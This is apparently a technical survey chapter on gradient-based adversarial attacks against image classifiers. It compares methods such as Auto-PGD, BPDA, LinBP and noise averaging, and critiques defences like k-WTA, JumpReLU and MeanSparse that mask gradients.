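*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that can halve its step size and restart from the best point. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, twice the largest change allowed to any pixel, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

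At each check, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. Eight halvings would shrink the step to $\epsilon/128$. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

The alternation in the two-pixel example would trigger the first rule, since only every second step raises the loss. The rule doesn't use the locations of the kinks, so overshooting on a smooth but strongly curved loss would trigger it too.

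Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD with fixed step sizes, on 43 models trained to resist changes of limited size per pixel. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy loss, and on 37 and 35 models with two other losses. The average improvements were small. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD reduced mean robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did worse had defences that masked the gradient, and the largest fixed step worked best on those.

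AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, including Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Since the four attacks fail for different reasons, we can't tell from these results how much of the overestimation came from jumps in the gradient.

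An attack can also check the loss at every step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) does this for attacks that change only a few pixels. Its attack uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels, then uses the true loss to decide whether to keep the change. In 17 of 18 settings, it was stronger than an ensemble of three attacks or within one percentage point of it, and it used less computation. The paper also derives bounds for each step, but notes that they explain its measurements rather than predict them, because ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth.

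### How reliable the gradient is in trained networks

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured the prediction error, $|F(x+d)-F(x)-\nabla F(x)\cdot d|$, on 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. With every pixel changed by 8/255, the error was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones. Setting part of the perturbation to zero reduced the error, even though the largest change to any pixel stayed the same. This is expected from the formula, because a shorter step crosses fewer kinks and each one contributes less.

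Attack directions also tend to contain more kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed every linear piece along lines from test images and found significantly more pieces in the FGSM direction than in random directions. For a network trained with PGD, the FGSM direction had about 1.22 times as many pieces. An image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions. The paper concludes that this falsifies Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which relies on networks being nearly linear.

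That conclusion is too strong, because a function can have many pieces and still be nearly straight. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared the class scores along a small adversarial step with their linear approximation and found a close match, though a looser one for an image on which AutoAttack had failed. The paper conjectures that networks are less linear in the adversarial directions of such images, which would make the approximation least accurate for the images that are hardest to attack.

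Other papers measure how much the gradient changes direction. *SORA* (2026) finds that an adversarial perturbation often changes the gradient's direction more than a random one does. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares successive gradients during PGD attacks on two adversarially trained models. At the first step, their cosine similarity averaged 0.758 for a model trained with a limit of 0.1, but only 0.198 (an angle of almost 80 degrees) for one trained with a limit of 0.2. The similarity rose later in the attack.

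Depth can help explain such low values. In a wide network with random weights and $k$ ReLU layers, if a fraction $p$ of the units in each layer switches, the cosine similarity of the gradients before and after is roughly $(1-p)^k$. This doesn't depend on the width, as in the earlier estimate for one layer. In the FGSM experiment on CIFAR-10, 7.73% of the units switched. With that value of $p$, the similarity is 0.92 for one layer, 0.67 for five and 0.20 for 20. Skip connections and training both change the result, so these figures are only a guide.

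*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured the prediction error for random perturbations on 10,000 ImageNet images and found it about 100 times smaller in robustly trained models than in an ordinary one. Part of this reduction may reflect smaller gradients, because the error is measured in absolute terms and robust training shrinks the gradient along with its jumps.

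Training can also make the gradient less reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with rewards for correct answers instead of cross-entropy. The gradients became smaller and their directions became very unstable. For a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell by only two or three percentage points. Adversarial images made on a network trained with cross-entropy still fooled the one trained with rewards, so much of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. The networks had the same architecture, so the presence of kinks can't explain the difference.

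*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) claims that ReLU itself masks the gradient. It attributes the better robustness of network intrusion detectors that use ReLU to the function's zero slope for negative inputs, which blocks the attacker's gradient at inactive units. But zero is the correct slope for an inactive unit. The gradient only lacks information about what would happen if the unit switched on. If the robustness came from this missing information, an attack that supplied it should remove the robustness.

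### BPDA: a different function in the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with non-differentiable operations. The attack runs the real network forwards to get the true output and loss. On the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of the non-differentiable operation with that of a similar differentiable function.

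The simplest case is a defence that processes an image before classifying it, for example to remove noise. The processed image $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, so BPDA treats $g$ as the identity in the backward pass. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$ and uses it to update $x$. If the operation is a layer inside the network, the attacker chooses a differentiable approximation of that layer.

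Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. Keeping the real operation in the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on one defence failed completely, and the attack on another became many times less effective. They also point out that BPDA can give a more useful gradient even when the network is already differentiable.

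A natural surrogate for ReLU is softplus with a sharpness $\beta$, whose slope is $\sigma(\beta z)$. A unit just below its threshold has a slope slightly below one half instead of zero, so the gradient includes some of the effect of switching it on. For max-pooling, a surrogate is the $L_p$ norm of the entries, $(\sum_i z_i^p)^{1/p}$. With $p=5$ and positive entries, an entry at 90% of the largest gets 66% as much gradient as the largest, and an entry at half the largest gets about 6%. This helps with the earlier pooling window with several nearly equal pixels, because the attacker now changes all of them at once.

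In the two-pixel example, softplus with $\beta=20$ has a slope of 0.40 at the starting point, so the first entry of the gradient becomes $1-3\times0.40=-0.20$. FGSM then moves to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, where the loss is −0.05 instead of −0.09. But PGD with a step size of 0.02 ends up alternating between losses of 0.03 and 0.05, and never reaches the 0.07 it reached with the true gradient. The surrogate's slope starts to change before the input reaches the kink, which helps a long step, but it is wrong close to the kink, which harms a short one. With $\beta=50$, the surrogate is so close to ReLU that FGSM moves in the same direction as it does with the true gradient.

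### Correcting for switching units

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan used BPDA to estimate how much robust accuracy depends on switching in ordinary networks. They replaced ReLU with softplus and max-pooling with $L_p$-norm pooling in the backward pass. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, at a limit of 4/255. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

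| Dataset and network | FGSM | FGSM with BPDA | PGD | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 19.50 | 18.41 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, small network with batch normalisation | 28.66 | 26.92 | 6.26 | 6.11 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 21.90 | 15.87 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| SVHN, small network with batch normalisation | 28.60 | 24.35 | 2.80 | 2.60 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 49.74 | 39.69 | 4.06 | 3.79 |
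| TinyImageNet, VGG11 | 11.32 | 11.30 | 7.94 | 7.98 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG11 with batch normalisation | 4.16 | 3.82 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 19.78 | 18.24 | 2.02 | 1.58 |

BPDA had the largest effect on the WideResNet on SVHN, where it lowered robust accuracy by 10 percentage points under FGSM but by only 0.27 under PGD. The error formula explains why. If an attack divides a path into $K$ equal steps and computes a new gradient at each, each step crosses about $1/K$ as many kinks, and $\Delta_i\cdot d$ is also $1/K$ as large. The error over the whole path therefore shrinks to about $1/K$ of its original size, whether the jumps all have the same sign or have random signs. PGD can also turn when the gradient changes, and it had already defeated the network on about 96% of the images without BPDA, which left little to improve.

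The comparison exaggerates the effect on FGSM. Lee and Chandrakasan applied BPDA only to images on which the plain attack had failed, and counted an image as robust if both attacks failed. PGD uses random starting points, so they gave plain PGD extra starts to match. FGSM always produces the same perturbation for a given image, so the plain version had one attempt while the corrected version effectively had two. Some of the 10-point fall may come from the second attempt rather than from a better gradient. BPDA made PGD slightly weaker in two cases for a similar reason, since another random start can help more than the surrogate.

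Rounding usually weakened the attacks more than jumps in the gradient did. When a network is very confident, its cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and rounding can destroy the gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for this by aiming at the second most likely class. For the TinyImageNet WideResNet, this cut robust accuracy under FGSM from 19.78% to 3.36%, whereas BPDA cut it only to 18.24%. For the WideResNet on SVHN, however, BPDA cut accuracy more.

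The switching rates given earlier come from the small CIFAR-10 network, not the SVHN network with the 10-point fall, so the study can't show that more switching causes a larger overestimate. The study is also a 2020 preprint. All the networks in the table had ordinary training, but Lee and Chandrakasan also tested one adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with every correction combined. Its robust accuracy fell from 67.62% to 66.46% under FGSM and from 65.58% to 64.82% under PGD. Judging by these corrections, switching can account for only a small part of that model's measured robustness.

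Lee and Chandrakasan compared the attacks with an exact answer for an MNIST network trained to be provably robust. An exhaustive optimisation method showed that 52.40% of the images had no adversarial perturbation within the limit. PGD gave a robust accuracy of 54.96%, so it missed adversarial inputs for 2.56% of the images. The corrections reduced the measured robust accuracy to 54.09%, closing about a third of the gap. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute most of this improvement on the MNIST models to the correction for non-differentiability.

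A switching count has no direct equivalent in a network that uses GELU and softmax attention, because no unit has a threshold to cross. Gradient similarity and prediction error still apply, and a steep attention layer can lower the similarity and raise the error. Training with smooth activations differs from BPDA because it changes the network rather than the attack.

### Attacking unseen models with an altered gradient

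An attacker who can't see a target model's weights can make adversarial images on another model, the source, and hope they also fool the target. Images that do are said to transfer. Guo, Li and Chen (2020) found in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that images transfer much better if the attack ignores ReLU in part of the backward pass. They call this linear backpropagation, or LinBP.

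LinBP leaves the forward pass unchanged, but its backward pass omits the matrices $\Sigma^{(l)}$, which block the true gradient at inactive units, only from some layer onwards. This is a form of BPDA with the identity as the surrogate for ReLU, so the backward pass through those layers uses a slope of 1 for inactive units, however far they are below their thresholds.

Residual blocks need an adjustment because they add a skip connection to the output of a few layers. In the later blocks, most ReLU units may be off, so removing the matrices there would send too much gradient through the layers relative to the skip connection. Guo and colleagues therefore rescale the gradient through the layers to its original size.

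The table below gives percentage success rates on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.03. The source network is VGG-19, and the other three networks are unseen targets. I-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM, similar to PGD but without a random start. "ReLU removed" means the attack omits ReLU from the last two blocks in both the forward and backward passes, without retraining the network.

| Attack | Gradient | VGG-19 | WideResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
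|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | true | 66.68 | 39.52 | 42.36 | 39.86 |
| FGSM | ReLU removed | 45.00 | 28.70 | 30.96 | 27.42 |
| FGSM | LinBP | 92.50 | 55.64 | 59.70 | 55.82 |
| I-FGSM | true | 99.96 | 64.32 | 64.82 | 61.92 |
| I-FGSM | ReLU removed | 90.86 | 76.70 | 77.44 | 75.02 |
| I-FGSM | LinBP | 100.00 | 91.60 | 92.06 | 89.86 |

On VGG-19 itself, FGSM fails on a third of the images with the true gradient but on only 7.5% with LinBP's incorrect one, so the correct gradient isn't always the most useful for an attack. The iterative attack can barely improve, because it already succeeds on 99.96% of the images with the true gradient. The WideResNet on SVHN followed the same pattern.

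LinBP improves the iterative attack by about 27 percentage points on the unseen networks. The kinks of the source network don't hinder that attack, so the improvement can't come from a better search on the source. Guo and colleagues attribute it to linearity, in line with Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that different networks share adversarial examples because they all resemble linear models. The exact on/off pattern is specific to one network, so a gradient that depends less on it may fit other networks better.

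*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers another explanation. It analyses a simplified version of LinBP with infinitely small steps and argues that the resulting perturbations have weaker interactions, meaning that the effect of changing one part of the image depends less on changes elsewhere. The analysis is awkward because LinBP's forward and backward passes belong to different functions, so its "gradient" need not be the gradient of any single loss. *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021) also applies LinBP to the gradient with respect to the weights, for use in training.

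### Searching one linear region at a time

Inside a single region no step crosses a kink, so the linear prediction of the class scores has no error. Before AutoAttack, Croce and Hein built an attack on this fact. Given a point $y$ and its region $Q(y)$, it uses the affine scores $Vx+a$ of that region to find the smallest perturbation that changes class $c$ to class $l$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad (V_l-V_c)\cdot(x+\delta)+a_l-a_c\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in Q(y).$$

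This is a convex problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and solving it requires no step size. Choosing the regions is difficult because the solution usually sits where many borders meet, so the best region found so far has too many neighbours to check. The attack therefore starts from the result of a fast method called DeepFool, samples random points around the best solutions so far and solves the problem in each point's region. With the settings in the paper, it checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

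Croce and Hein compared several attacks with the exact optimum, the smallest possible perturbation, on 50 MNIST images. They used one network with a hidden layer of 50 units and another with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. The next table gives the size of each attack's perturbation divided by the size of the optimum.

| Attack | One hidden layer: mean | One hidden layer: worst | Two hidden layers: mean | Two hidden layers: worst |
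|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |

The linear-region attack found the optimum for all 50 images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent, was only 3% to 7% above the optimum on average but 45% above it in the worst case. Without kinks, these classifiers would be linear and the problem would be easy, so the gap roughly indicates how much kinks hinder a gradient attack. However, the gap also reflects early stopping and imperfect settings, and the networks are tiny.

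Croce and colleagues later extended the attack to convolutional and residual networks, including one with over 2.8 million units. They never compute the large constraint matrix, because their solver only needs its products with vectors. They also record the activation pattern of each region they check to avoid solving the same problem twice. Each run covers only 400 or 500 regions, a tiny fraction of the total, yet the attack was almost always the best or close to it. Established attacks overestimated robustness to changes of limited Euclidean length, sometimes by a large margin, especially for provably robust networks and for networks adversarially trained against changes limited per pixel.

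### Kinks in the attacker's own objective

The attacker's objective can add kinks of its own, and these may be worth having. One of the losses in AutoAttack is the difference of logits ratio,

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. It has kinks where classes change rank, whereas cross-entropy is a smooth function of the scores. Yet on the 43 models, the mean robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 48.53% with this loss and 54.00% with cross-entropy. The ratio stays the same if a model multiplies all its scores by a constant, but cross-entropy loses its gradient when the scores are large. On one defended model, Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel until they rescaled the scores. A vanishing gradient does far more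 harm to an attack than a kink.

The maximum norm has a kink that does cause trouble. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation by minimising its size plus a penalty for not reaching the target class. If size means the largest change to any pixel, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, the size term has a non-zero gradient only at the pixel with the largest change, as in max-pooling over the whole image.

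Suppose an attack has changed two pixels by 0.100 and 0.099. At each step, the size term lowers the larger change by 0.010, while the penalty for missing the target class raises both by 0.005. After one step, the changes are 0.095 and 0.104. After two, they are 0.100 and 0.099 again, so the attack keeps repeating the same two steps.

Carlini and Wagner replace the maximum with

$$\sum_i\max(0,\;|\delta_i|-\tau),$$

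which penalises every change larger than a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=0.094$, both pixels in the example are above the threshold, so both changes shrink in the first step, to 0.095 and 0.094. Whenever all the changes fit below $\tau$, the attack lowers $\tau$ and continues. The new term still has a kink for each pixel, but near-ties no longer matter, because the penalty acts on all the large changes together. PGD has no such problem, since it enforces the limit by projection and leaves the size of the perturbation out of its loss.

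## Networks whose output itself jumps, and whether this works as a defence

Kinks do little to hinder an attack that takes many steps, so some defences make the network's output itself jump. The gradient then describes only a tiny plateau around the input. The adversarial inputs still exist, however, and an attacker can often find them by averaging over random noise. Such an attack removed almost all the claimed robustness of k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to make gradients useless. The outputs of quantised networks and networks with routed experts also jump, but for reasons unrelated to security.

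### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, start from evidence that highly accurate classifiers always have adversarial inputs. They therefore try to make these inputs hard to find instead of removing them. Their method replaces every ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

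$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A convolutional layer selects its winners from the values across all channels and positions together. The winners make up a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of each layer's values, and $\gamma$ is 0.1 or 0.2 in the main experiments.

Suppose unit $i$ has the smallest value among the $k$ winners, and the values of units $i$ and $j$ meet at $t$. When unit $j$ replaces unit $i$ as a winner, the output of unit $i$ drops from $t$ to 0 and the output of unit $j$ rises from 0 to $t$. The input to the next activation therefore jumps by $t(W_j-W_i)$, where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights that the next layer applies to the two units. For example, let $k=1$, let the two largest values be 1.00 and 0.99, and let their weights be 2 and −1. The input to the next activation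 is then 2.00. If the first value falls to 0.98, the second unit wins and the input becomes −0.99. With ReLU, the same change would have lowered the input by only 0.04.

A smaller $\gamma$ makes each jump larger, because a unit needs a higher value to win. If the values in a layer follow a standard normal distribution, the threshold is 0.84 for $\gamma=0.2$ and 1.28 for $\gamma=0.1$.

The jumps hinder an attacker only if small perturbations are likely to cross them. Xiao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for one layer with random weights and zero biases. Let the input $x$ have $m$ entries and let the layer have $l$ units. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number does not change the winners, so the theorem uses the distance $d$ to another input $x'$ measured perpendicular to $x$. If $d^2/\|x\|^2\ge\beta$ and, for some constant $C$,

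$$l\;\ge\; C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta},$$

then the two inputs have different sets of winners with probability at least $1-2^{-m}$.

Unless $C$ is tiny, the theorem requires enormous layers. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\gamma=0.1$ and an attack step of 2/255, $\beta$ is about 0.00025 and the bound is about 2.3 billion units times $C$. But a typical perturbation of that size changes the winners in much smaller layers. It would replace about 72 of the 6,554 winners in a random layer of 65,536 units, by the same kind of estimate as for ReLU units. The jumps are therefore dense in practice, although the theorem does not prove this for layers of realistic size.

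The output also jumps when the weights change, yet Xiao and colleagues had no difficulty training their networks, though for $\gamma$ below 0.2 they started with a larger value and lowered it gradually. They explain this partly with a second theorem, which says that if the layer is wide enough, different training inputs have separate sets of winners. Training could then fit each input almost independently. This can't hold for a whole dataset at $\gamma=0.1$, because each set of winners takes up a tenth of the layer, so at most ten inputs can have separate sets. Xiao and colleagues accept that the sets overlap in practice. They also point out that the training loss is a sum over many images and a weight update changes the winners for only a few of them, so the jumps barely affect the total.

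Xiao et al. expected BPDA, which uses a differentiable surrogate in the backward pass, to fail against k-WTA. They knew of no smooth approximation to the activation, and an attacker would have to use one in every layer, so the errors would accumulate. But an attacker can instead smooth the loss of the whole network by averaging it over noisy copies of one image. This evens out the jumps much as summing the loss over many images does in training.

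### The averaging attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including k-WTA, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They first ran PGD on the released k-WTA models for 400 steps, where the original evaluation had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial inputs by chance. When they moved an image in a random direction, the gap between the top scores repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level, all within a change of 0.1%.

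At each of its 100 steps, their final attack averaged gradients over 20,000 copies of the current image, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 8/255 added to every pixel. That adds up to two million gradient computations per image. The next table gives accuracies in per cent for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255. The third column gives the lowest accuracy that Xiao and colleagues found under any of their attacks.

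| Training and activation | No attack | Original evaluation | Averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Ordinary, k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | not tested |
| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the claimed accuracy for the last row as 50.0%.)

The last row shows that k-WTA made adversarial training worse. For comparison, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, measured 47.77% under Auto-PGD for an adversarially trained ReLU network of the same type at the same limit. If the jumps stop PGD from finding adversarial inputs during training, the network never learns to resist those inputs, much like the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM.

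An attacker can also work without the defended network's gradient. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) trained a substitute network on the labels the defended network gave its training images, attacked the substitute, and tried the resulting images on the defended network. In almost every case, k-WTA did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse. This held on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and for attackers with from 1% to 100% of the training images. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results on CIFAR-10 to a different software implementation that lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. They did not combine k-WTA with adversarial training.

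### What an averaged gradient estimates

Adding noise replaces the loss $F$ with a blurred version,

$$F_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\sigma u)\big],$$

where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. With $\sigma=8/255$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, the same as a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full limit. The blur therefore averages over distances as large as the attacker can move, and plateaus hundreds of times narrower disappear. What remains is the large-scale trend of the loss, which is what the attacker needs.

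If $F$ has kinks but no value jumps, the average of its gradients at the noisy inputs is exactly the gradient of $F_\sigma$. If $F$ has value jumps, there is a second term:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x+\sigma u)\big]+\int_S J(s)\,n(s)\,p_\sigma(s-x)\,ds.$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs where $F$ jumps, $n(s)$ is the unit vector perpendicular to $S$, $J(s)$ is the change in value on crossing $S$ in that direction, and $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. Averaging gradients estimates only the first term, the average slope of the pieces between the jumps. With more than one input variable, that average need not be the gradient of any function.

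Finite differences estimate both terms, because they use the values of the loss:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{2\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(F(x+\sigma u)-F(x-\sigma u)\big)\,u\big].$$

The difference between the two methods can reverse the direction of the attack. The table below compares them at $x=0.005$ for three losses of one variable, with $\sigma=0.05$. The last column gives the actual change in the loss per unit of distance when the attacker moves 0.05 to the right.

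| Loss | Gradient | Average of gradients | Finite differences | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine-kink loss from the background section | −1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| Slope of −1, with a jump of +0.03 at each multiple of 0.01 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| $x$ rounded down to a multiple of 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker can find the better direction on the nine-kink loss by averaging gradients. This fails for the loss in the second row because every gradient is −1, so the average is also −1 even though the loss rises to the right.

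It is unclear which method produced the results against k-WTA. Tramèr and colleagues propose finite differences in their text, but their formula averages gradients. The formula also divides by $\sigma$, which is needed for finite differences but not for an average of gradients.

Averaging gradients could still have worked, because in a single unit the jump's contribution, which the average misses, has the same sign as the average slope. Take a unit that outputs its input $z$ when $z$ exceeds a threshold of 1, and zero otherwise. At $z=0.9$ its slope is 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 on $z$, the average slope is 0.31, and the jump adds another 1.76 to the slope of the average output. An attacker who averages gradients therefore gives this unit far too little weight but moves it in the right direction. A k-WTA unit behaves similarly. In a deep network, the contributions from slopes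 and jumps can still point in different directions, as in the second row of the table.

Finite differences need many samples in high dimensions. Even if the loss were exactly linear, 10,000 pairs of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image would give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the true gradient, whereas a single backpropagated gradient would be exact. Jumps in the loss add further sampling noise. Using 20,000 copies per step is therefore reasonable.

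### JumpReLU as a retrofit

Erichson and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which outputs zero up to a positive threshold $\kappa$, as a defence for networks that are already trained. The owner replaces every ReLU with a JumpReLU and chooses $\kappa$ using validation data, without retraining. Increasing $\kappa$ lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The next table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10. The attacker has full access to the network and runs PGD for seven steps.

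| Network and training | $\kappa$ | No attack: ReLU | No attack: JumpReLU | PGD: ReLU | PGD: JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 0.4 | 89.46 | 87.52 | 6.38 | 18.56 |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 0.07 | 94.31 | 92.58 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| WideResNet, adversarial | 0.07 | 93.72 | 93.01 | 60.43 | 67.89 |
| MobileNetV2, adversarial | 0.06 | 91.69 | 90.12 | 53.98 | 59.66 |

Seven steps are very few for a network whose output jumps. Erichson and colleagues themselves found that PGD takes more steps to fool a retrofitted network as often as the original. The adversarial training used FGSM, which is also a weak choice.

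The same experiments contain stronger evidence of gradient masking. Erichson and colleagues measured the average perturbation each attack needed to fool the adversarially trained WideResNet, as a percentage of the size of the image. With ReLU, two versions of DeepFool needed 6.4% and 7.5%, and a trust-region attack needed 4.8%. With JumpReLU, DeepFool needed about 44%, but the trust-region attack needed only 6.1%, about a quarter more than with ReLU. Any successful perturbation is an upper limit on the smallest one that would work, so the sevenfold increase under DeepFool mostly reflects a failure of that attack.

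Adversarial images made on a network with a small jump also fooled networks with larger jumps, but not the other way around. An attacker could therefore compute gradients on a copy with the jumps reduced or removed. For the ordinary WideResNet, images made on the original ReLU version left the JumpReLU version with 0.39% accuracy, compared with 0.95% when it was attacked directly. For the small network, the direct attack was much stronger, leaving 18.56% accuracy compared with 45.75% for images made on the ReLU version, so removing the jumps doesn't always make the attack stronger.

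### MeanSparse on adversarially trained models

MeanSparse also adds value jumps after training, but only to models that already resist attacks. Before each activation function, it replaces a value $a$ with the average $\mu$ of its channel whenever the two are close:

$$a\;\mapsto\;\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha s,\\ a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the channel over the training set. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average tell the classifier little but remain useful to an attacker. The output jumps by $\alpha s$ at each edge of the band, and the derivative inside the band is zero. If the values were normally distributed, a band with $\alpha=0.2$ would contain 16% of them.

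Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to the top-ranked models on RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after.

| Dataset and limit | No attack: before | No attack: after | AutoAttack: before | AutoAttack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, change per pixel | 93.68 | 93.63 | 73.71 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length | 95.54 | 95.49 | 84.97 | 87.28 |
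| CIFAR-100, change per pixel | 75.22 | 75.17 | 42.67 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, change per pixel | 78.92 | 78.86 | 59.56 | 62.12 |

Gradient masking could explain gains this small, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. They ran two further tests on an adversarially trained 18-layer network with GELU. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse with $\alpha=0.2$ raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalises changes to values inside the bands, where MeanSparse would erase them. With MeanSparse, accuracy was 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 53.56% under the adaptive attack, still above the 51.56% of the network without MeanSparse.

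Both tests suggest that part of the gain is real, but neither is strong enough to settle the question. The original network kept 57.37% accuracy under Square Attack and 49.12% under Auto-PGD, so Square Attack misses many adversarial inputs even without MeanSparse. The adaptive attack still relies on gradient ascent through a network with many zero derivatives. Stronger tests are easy to construct. MeanSparse changes each value by at most $\alpha s$, so BPDA can use the identity as a close surrogate. Adversarial images can also be transferred from the original model, which is nearly identical, and Tramèr and colleagues expect transfer attacks to be strong in that case.

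The jumps provide little protection by themselves. On a network with ordinary training, MeanSparse with $\alpha=0.35$ raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 4.86% to 14.52% at a perturbation limit of 2/255, but only from 0% to 0.03% at 4/255.

### Quantised networks

Rounding the activations makes the exact gradient zero almost everywhere, but Tramèr and colleagues show why this provides no security with a simple example. Rounding an undefended network's class scores extremely finely hardly changes the classifier, yet it makes an attack that uses the exact gradient fail completely. An attacker could still use finite differences to find a direction in which to change the input, or could remove the rounding.

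Rounding is the extreme case of the two-term formula, because the slope of the blurred function comes entirely from the jumps. Averaging exact gradients gives zero for any amount of noise. With finite differences, adding noise before rounding with a standard deviation of half a rounding step is enough to recover the slope of the unrounded function to within 1.5%. BPDA, with the identity replacing rounding in the backward pass, takes less computation because it needs only one such pass. The failure of a gradient attack on a quantised network is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker replaced the derivative of the rounding.

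### Mixtures of experts

Expert routing causes fewer but potentially larger jumps. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* tested whether this makes image classifiers easier to attack. It compared a vision transformer with a version in which every second feed-forward layer has 32 experts and selects two for each image patch. After training on ImageNet, the ordinary (dense) model misclassified 19.3% of unperturbed images and the routed one misclassified 17.8%.

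The routed model had a lower error rate than the dense model over a wide range of perturbation limits, under both 40-step PGD and 100-step Auto-PGD. The same was true after adversarial training. Extra computation may explain part of the advantage, because the routed model needs 12.4 billion operations per image and the dense one needs 8.9 billion. A larger dense model roughly matched the routed one, but it needed 17.9 billion.

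The attacks did change the routing. In the first routed layer, the average mismatch between the experts selected before and after the attack reached about 0.2 under PGD and 0.5 under Auto-PGD, on a scale from 0 (the same experts) to 1 (entirely different experts). Because accuracy still held up, the paper suggests that the experts on either side of a routing boundary have similar outputs, which would make the jumps small. Tran Huu and colleagues found a large jump, but they were looking for one, so their result does not contradict this.

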